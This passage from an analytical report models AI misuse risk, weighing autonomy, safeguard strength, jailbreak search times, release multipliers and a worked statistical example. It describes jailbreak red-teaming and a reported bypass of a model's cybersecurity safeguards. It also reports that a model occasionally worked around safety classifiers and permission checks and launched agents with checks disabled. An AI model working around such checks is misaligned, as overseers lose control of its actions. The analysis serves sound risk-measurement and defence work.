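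A workable division would count the assets an agent can reach as exposure and its freedom to act on them without approval as hazard. The risk estimate can be correct whether autonomy is classed as exposure or hazard, provided that the model counts it only once. If unsupervised runs cause three times as much damage as supervised ones, a model that counts autonomy under both headings will multiply the loss by nine instead of three.

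### Forecasting autonomy levels

If autonomy is part of the hazard, calculating the risk integral requires the yearly number of runs at each autonomy level. Usage data support only rough, short-term forecasts of these numbers.

Autonomy level is hard to forecast from Anthropic's index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. A straight line through these two points gives 51 percent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is common for the spread of new technology, gives at least 92 percent. Neither can forecast level 5, where the worst harm seems most likely, because there is no data for it yet.

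The index also describes one company's internal work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic adds that the numbers would shift if developers coordinated to slow down. Forecasting the index would therefore require forecasting policy, which seismologists don't have to do because policy doesn't affect earthquakes.

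Practised autonomy can also fall. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, after August 2025, users of the Claude.ai chat service moved back from delegating whole tasks to working with Claude. Claude Code's longest turns got longer that autumn, so a forecast based on either trend would have been wrong for the other product.

Larger datasets don't solve this problem. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but it includes only interactive sessions and so leaves out unattended runs, which are the most autonomous. Criminals who run their own copies of a model don't appear in any developer's data.

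Someone decides how much autonomy to grant an agent and could report that decision, which is one advantage autonomy has over capability. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue developers autonomy certificates describing how their agents behave. A public register of certificates and yearly usage would supply the missing counts for certified agents, though still not for criminals' agents.

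## How does safeguard strength fare?

Safeguard strength probably has a large effect on damage from misuse, but it is hard to measure. Test results depend on who runs the test, apply to only one kind of request and can go out of date within days. Anthropic has released the same model with two sets of safeguards, which would allow a direct test of whether capability alone is sufficient, but nobody appears to have published data on the damage done with each version.

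### Hours, refusals and severity grades

One measure is the time an expert needs to get past the safeguards. Testers for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* posed as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a system to answer many different harmful requests. They found one in every system they tested. The time they needed to find one for biological misuse requests rose roughly fortyfold between two leading systems released six months apart, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

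The time has no maximum, so this measure can't saturate as a benchmark does. The natural logarithm of the time is a convenient scale for the efficiency test, and it increases by 3.7 from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

But the hours experts need to break a safeguard may not predict what criminals can do. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, while someone who copies a published method may need very little time. The tests also check only whether the system answers, not whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

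Developers also measure the share of harmful requests that a system refuses or blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports this share for the classifiers for harmful cybersecurity requests. Fable 5.1 reached the maximum, so this test is saturated.

Percentages hide large differences near the maximum. A system that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests lets through ten times as many as one that blocks 99.9 percent. A better scale is

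$$S = -\ln(1 - r)$$

where r is the share blocked. Values of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent become 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, so every tenfold reduction in what gets through counts equally. Measuring such differences takes many requests, because a system that blocks 99 percent has a 37 percent chance of blocking all of the first 100.

The share of harmful requests blocked can also depend on the product. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled these requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds its own safety instructions.

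Another approach is to grade each jailbreak by severity. Anthropic published a draft scale in the summer of 2026 and noted that no agreed framework existed. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily someone could weaponize it, and how easily someone could discover it. The grades run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

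These grades are ordered categories, so they have the same statistical problems as autonomy levels. They also mix safeguard strength with capability. The same gap in the safeguards would get a higher grade in a more capable model, because it unlocks more capability. This would make it hard for a sufficiency test to separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the model's capability.

One number per system is too few for any of these measures. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological requests than for others. Some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. A study of cyberattacks would therefore need a value measured on cybersecurity requests.

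### Repeating the measurement

Two searches for a jailbreak can take very different amounts of time even if the safeguards haven't changed, whereas an engineer who runs the same ground motion through the same building model twice gets the same drift.

The fortyfold difference comes from one reported time for each system. To see how much chance could contribute, suppose that testers find jailbreaks at random moments but at a constant average rate. If one search takes time T, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average search time runs from 0.27T to 39.5T. That is 3 minutes to 6.6 hours for the first system and 1.9 hours to 277 hours for the second, so the intervals overlap.

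Under the same assumption, two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5 percent of comparisons. The second system is probably stronger, because the testers used a publicly known weakness in the first and had to develop a new method for the second, but the factor of 40 is a very rough estimate.

Ten independent searches would narrow the interval to between 0.59 and 2.1 times the average measured time. But testers remember what they learned in earlier searches, so each search needs a new team, and teams differ in skill.

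Some searches will fail. If testers give up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", which statisticians call a censored value. Leaving out censored values would remove the strongest systems from the data. Methods developed for survival times in medicine can include these values.

Chance also makes safeguard strength look less important than it is. Under the constant-rate assumption, the logarithm of a single search time has a standard deviation of 1.28 from chance alone. If the true strengths of different systems varied by the same amount, half the variance in the measurements would be noise, and a damage function fitted to them would have half the correct slope.

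### How a value ages

Safeguard strength falls when someone finds a jailbreak and rises again when the developer fixes it, whereas the peak ground acceleration of a past earthquake never changes.

The first version of Claude Fable 5 went through both changes within a month. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version for approved users. In the system card, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had broken them, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off public access.

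By early July, Anthropic had restored access with a new classifier. ThreatCluster reports that the classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the reported jailbreak. That figure covers only one known method, so it doesn't measure the strength of the safeguards as a whole.

The severity of the original jailbreak remained in dispute. CNAS quotes Anthropic describing it as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal", while the government considered it serious enough for an unprecedented restriction. If one database relied on Anthropic's judgement and another on the government's, they could record quite different safeguard strengths for the same system in the same week.

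An incident record would therefore need to include safeguard strength on the day of the attempt. If researchers used the value at launch instead, an attack that used the jailbreak would count as damage despite strong safeguards, and the measure would look less efficient than it is.

The safeguard strength of a downloadable model can only fall. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls.

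Ageing also makes safeguard strength hard to forecast, because ageing depends on when people find jailbreaks and how quickly developers respond. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that strength depends mostly on how much effort and money a company invests in defences. Forecasting safeguard strength therefore involves predicting company decisions.

### Hazard, exposure or vulnerability?

Safeguards could fit into any of the three parts of a catastrophe model, which are hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in an AI system, which suggests that safeguards belong under vulnerability. Anterola and colleagues treat the conditions of an AI model's release as exposure. Safeguards limit how much harmful help reaches an attacker, which suggests that they belong under hazard.

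Safeguards on an AI system change the hazard at the site, as a levee does by reducing the depth of water that reaches a house. A hospital's backups change its vulnerability, because they limit the damage from an attack that has already reached its network. They work like a raised floor, which reduces the damage to a house at a given depth of water.

If safeguards belong entirely to the hazard, their strength should stop predicting damage once researchers account for how much help each attacker received. It might still predict some of the damage, because a developer that detects misuse after the system has given some help could still limit the harm by warning the victim or closing the attacker's account. That part of a safeguard's effect is closer to vulnerability.

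As with autonomy, a risk model should count the effect of safeguards only once. An analyst who measures capability with safeguards on should not reduce the estimated loss for them again.

The comparison with a levee works only for misuse. When an AI agent causes harm that nobody asked for, there is no attacker whose effort can be measured, and the agent itself may get around the protections. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to complete a user's task. Together with very rare cases in which it started other agents with permission checks disabled, these made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. The number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak would not predict how often an agent does such things.

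### Full access or a multiplier

SaferAI's cyberattack models assume that attackers have full access, so a stronger safeguard has no effect on the estimated loss. Murray and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that attackers can get around safeguards or use a modified open-weight model (one anyone can download).

Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the loss by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model:

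$$H_r = s_r\, H_{\text{public}}$$

H_public is the expected yearly loss that AI adds when the model is available through a public API, an online service that other software can use. H_r is the loss under release condition r, and s_r is the multiplier. It has five components:

$$s = a\,c\,t\,d + l$$

- a is attackers' access to the model.
- c is how much of its capability they can still use.
- t is how much they can use it.
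- d is the failure to detect them.
- l is leakage, for example through theft of the model.

The table gives some of the multipliers and the resulting losses for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Release condition | Multiplier, low-skill attackers | Multiplier, state-level attackers | Yearly loss added by AI, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 135.8 |
| Public API | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.9 |
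| Safety-filtered API | 0.60 | 0.45 | 39.3 |
| Trusted API, for approved users | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.32 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | less than 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative and as "uncited author priors". Measuring them would require data on how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often jailbreaks succeed and how well developers protect accounts and model weights. Some of these data may not be public.

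In the table, release conditions affect the loss far more than capability does. The loss with open weights is more than 400 times the loss with a trusted API. Under a public API, the loss rises only from $49.9 billion to $67.9 billion when a model that never completes the 32-step simulated attack is replaced with one that completes it six times in ten. This is weak evidence that safeguards are the better intensity measure, because both effects follow from assumptions. The effect of capability is also smaller because the comparison changes only the losses from attacks on large organisations.

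The multiplier for a trusted API is 90 times as high for states as for low-skill attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume that identity checks stop almost all amateurs, while states can pose as legitimate customers. If that is right, safeguard strength is insufficient with respect to attacker type, and a damage function based on it would need a separate curve for each type.

The SaferAI assumption is closest to the open-weights case. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, it would overstate the loss AI adds by a factor of about 3.5 for a safety-filtered API and more than 400 for a trusted one.

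Full access may still be a realistic assumption for the world as a whole, because attackers can switch to another model. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models in late 2025. If so, strong safeguards on one model would delay an attack by several months but not prevent it. Safeguard strength could therefore be a good predictor of the damage done with that model but a poor predictor of total damage.

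Full access is also plausible for skilled attackers, because testers have found jailbreaks in every system they examined, but it is less plausible for amateurs. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase in loss in SaferAI's results, so the assumption of full access may matter most there.

Anterola and colleagues calculate how strong safeguards would have to be. To keep the expected loss added by AI below $1 billion a year, the multiplier would have to be no more than

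$$s_{\max} = \frac{1}{67.9} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percent of the exposure from a public API. The safety-filtered API in the table averages 58 percent, so it would need a further reduction by a factor of about 39. Making a jailbreak take forty times as many expert hours might achieve much more or much less than that, because nobody has measured how hours translate into exposure.

The target is harder to meet once ageing is included. Suppose a system's multiplier is 0.01 in normal weeks but 1 in the one week each year when a jailbreak is circulating. The yearly average is (1 + 51 × 0.01)/52, or 0.029, almost twice the target. Two thirds of the yearly exposure comes from that one week. If tested in any other week, the system would appear to meet the target.

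### One model, two sets of safeguards

Researchers usually can't separate the effects of capability and safeguards, because most pairs of AI models differ in both. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, differ only in their level of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls them the same model, and the system card confirms that their weights are identical. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable is generally available, while Mythos is limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

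The pair is therefore a natural test of whether capability alone is sufficient. If otherwise similar attempts at misuse did more damage with Mythos, a capability score would be insufficient. Hidden differences in training or skill could explain such a result for models from two developers, but not for this pair.

The outcome depends partly on what the capability score measures. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off, and in one test the model wrote working exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities in 245 of 250 attempts. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the classifiers triggered throughout Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the company concludes that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

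One set of weights therefore has two possible scores. A score measured with the safeguards off is the same for Fable and Mythos, so it can't predict any difference in damage between them. A score for the product as customers receive it would be much lower for Fable and might predict the difference well.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 should get nearly the same score on cybersecurity tests when tested as deployed, although their weights differ. If Fable led to more damage, the deployed score would also be insufficient. This could happen because Fable's safeguards allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, and Fable, the stronger model, handles those requests itself.

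Neither comparison is possible with public data. Anthropic doesn't report cybersecurity results for Fable 5.1, so there isn't even a measured proxy for damage. A real test would need the number of misuse attempts with each version, including failed ones, and the loss from each. The absence of a known disaster wouldn't help much. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on that risk, but that bound can't distinguish between two versions of a model.

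Even complete records could mislead, because the two versions have different users. Anthropic vets Mythos users, and vetted professionals presumably attempt fewer crimes than the general public, so Mythos might be involved in less damage despite its weaker safeguards. A fair comparison would require similar people attempting similar things with each version.

Serious misuse is also rare. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded with one version and 2 in 1,000 with the other, a study would need about 23,500 attempts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

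An experiment could get around both problems. Researchers could randomly assign approved testers to one version or the other and let them attack a simulated network. If 60 percent of attempts succeeded with Mythos and 10 percent with Fable, fewer than 20 attempts with each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to one model and to simulated damage. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the pair released in June, could provide a second comparison.

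### An invented example

The following example is invented and uses no data about real AI systems. It shows how the ranking of the three measures can change even if the way they cause damage stays the same. Suppose that

$$\ln L = C + 0.8A - 1.2S + e$$

L is the loss, C the capability score, A the autonomy level (treated here as continuous) and S the safeguard strength. Each measure has an average of zero, so a negative S means weaker safeguards than average. The noise e has a standard deviation of 0.5.

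**Independent measures.** At first, C, A and S are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The variances of the four terms then add up:

$$1^2 + 0.8^2 + 1.2^2 + 0.5^2 = 1 + 0.64 + 1.44 + 0.25 = 3.33$$

Knowing one measure removes its term, and the square root of the rest is the dispersion:

- Capability alone leaves √(0.64 + 1.44 + 0.25) = √2.33 = 1.53.
- Autonomy alone leaves √(1 + 1.44 + 0.25) = √2.69 = 1.64.
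- Safeguards alone leave √(1 + 0.64 + 0.25) = √1.89 = 1.37.

Safeguards rank first because they have the largest coefficient. Capability and safeguards together leave a residual standard deviation of √(0.64 + 0.25), or 0.94. For the same precision, an analyst who used capability alone would need 2.6 times as many events as one who used both.

If a regulation made all developers adopt similar protections, reducing the standard deviation of S to 0.2, the safeguard term would contribute only (1.2 × 0.2)², or about 0.058, to the variance.

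- Capability alone leaves √(0.64 + 0.058 + 0.25) = 0.97.
- Autonomy alone leaves √(1 + 0.058 + 0.25) = 1.14.
- Safeguards alone still leave 1.37.

Capability now ranks first and safeguard strength (S) last. A unit of S prevents as much damage as before, but S differs too little between the systems to explain much of the variation in loss.

**Stronger safeguards on stronger models.** In the final case, S again has a standard deviation of 1, but C and S have a correlation of 0.7. Developers might well protect their most capable models best. Anthropic, for example, says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cybersecurity skills.

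An extra unit of capability now comes with 0.7 extra units of safeguards on average. A line fitted to capability alone combines the two effects:

$$1 - 1.2 \times 0.7 = 0.16$$

One unit of capability actually multiplies the loss by e¹, or 2.7. The fitted line shows an increase of only 17 percent, so capability looks almost harmless.

The error becomes serious for a capable model with weak safeguards. With C = 2, S = −1 and A = 0, the true log loss is 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, ignoring noise. The capability-only line predicts 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, so it underpredicts the typical loss by a factor of e^2.88, or about 18.

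Such a model would be rare in these data. At C = 2, safeguard strength averages 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so a value of −1 is 3.4 standard deviations below average. But anyone who stole a well-protected model and removed its safeguards would create exactly this combination. Although the curve would fit ordinary cases, it would fail in this one, which might matter most.

The correlation also changes the ranking. Capability and safeguards now partly cancel out, so their combined variance is 1 + 1.44 − 2 × 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.76. Autonomy alone therefore leaves a residual standard deviation of √(0.76 + 0.25), or 1.00, which is lower than with capability or safeguards alone.

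| Population | Capability | Autonomy | Safeguards | Capability and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 1.53 | 1.64 | **1.37** | 0.94 |
| Safeguards nearly uniform | **0.97** | 1.14 | 1.37 | 0.94 |
| Capability and safeguards correlated | 1.27 | **1.00** | 1.18 | 0.94 |

Each measure ranks first in one of the three populations, so the ranking depends on the mix of events. The Van Nuys study showed the same dependence, but this is an extreme case.

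Real systems may have a weaker correlation than 0.7. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31. At that correlation, the fitted slope would be 0.63, and the line would underpredict the example model's loss by a factor of about seven. The comparison covers models released up to October 2025, and the correlation may have risen since then if developers now reserve their strongest protections for their most capable models.

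A sufficiency test could reveal the problem. With a correlation of 0.7, the residuals from the capability-only line have a slope of −1.2 × (1 − 0.7²), or −0.61, on safeguard strength. Detecting that slope reliably would take roughly 30 independent models with measured safeguard strength. A regression on both measures would recover the true coefficients, 1 for capability and −1.2 for safeguard strength, apart from random error. Its dispersion is 0.94 in all three populations, because the remaining variation comes only from autonomy and noise.
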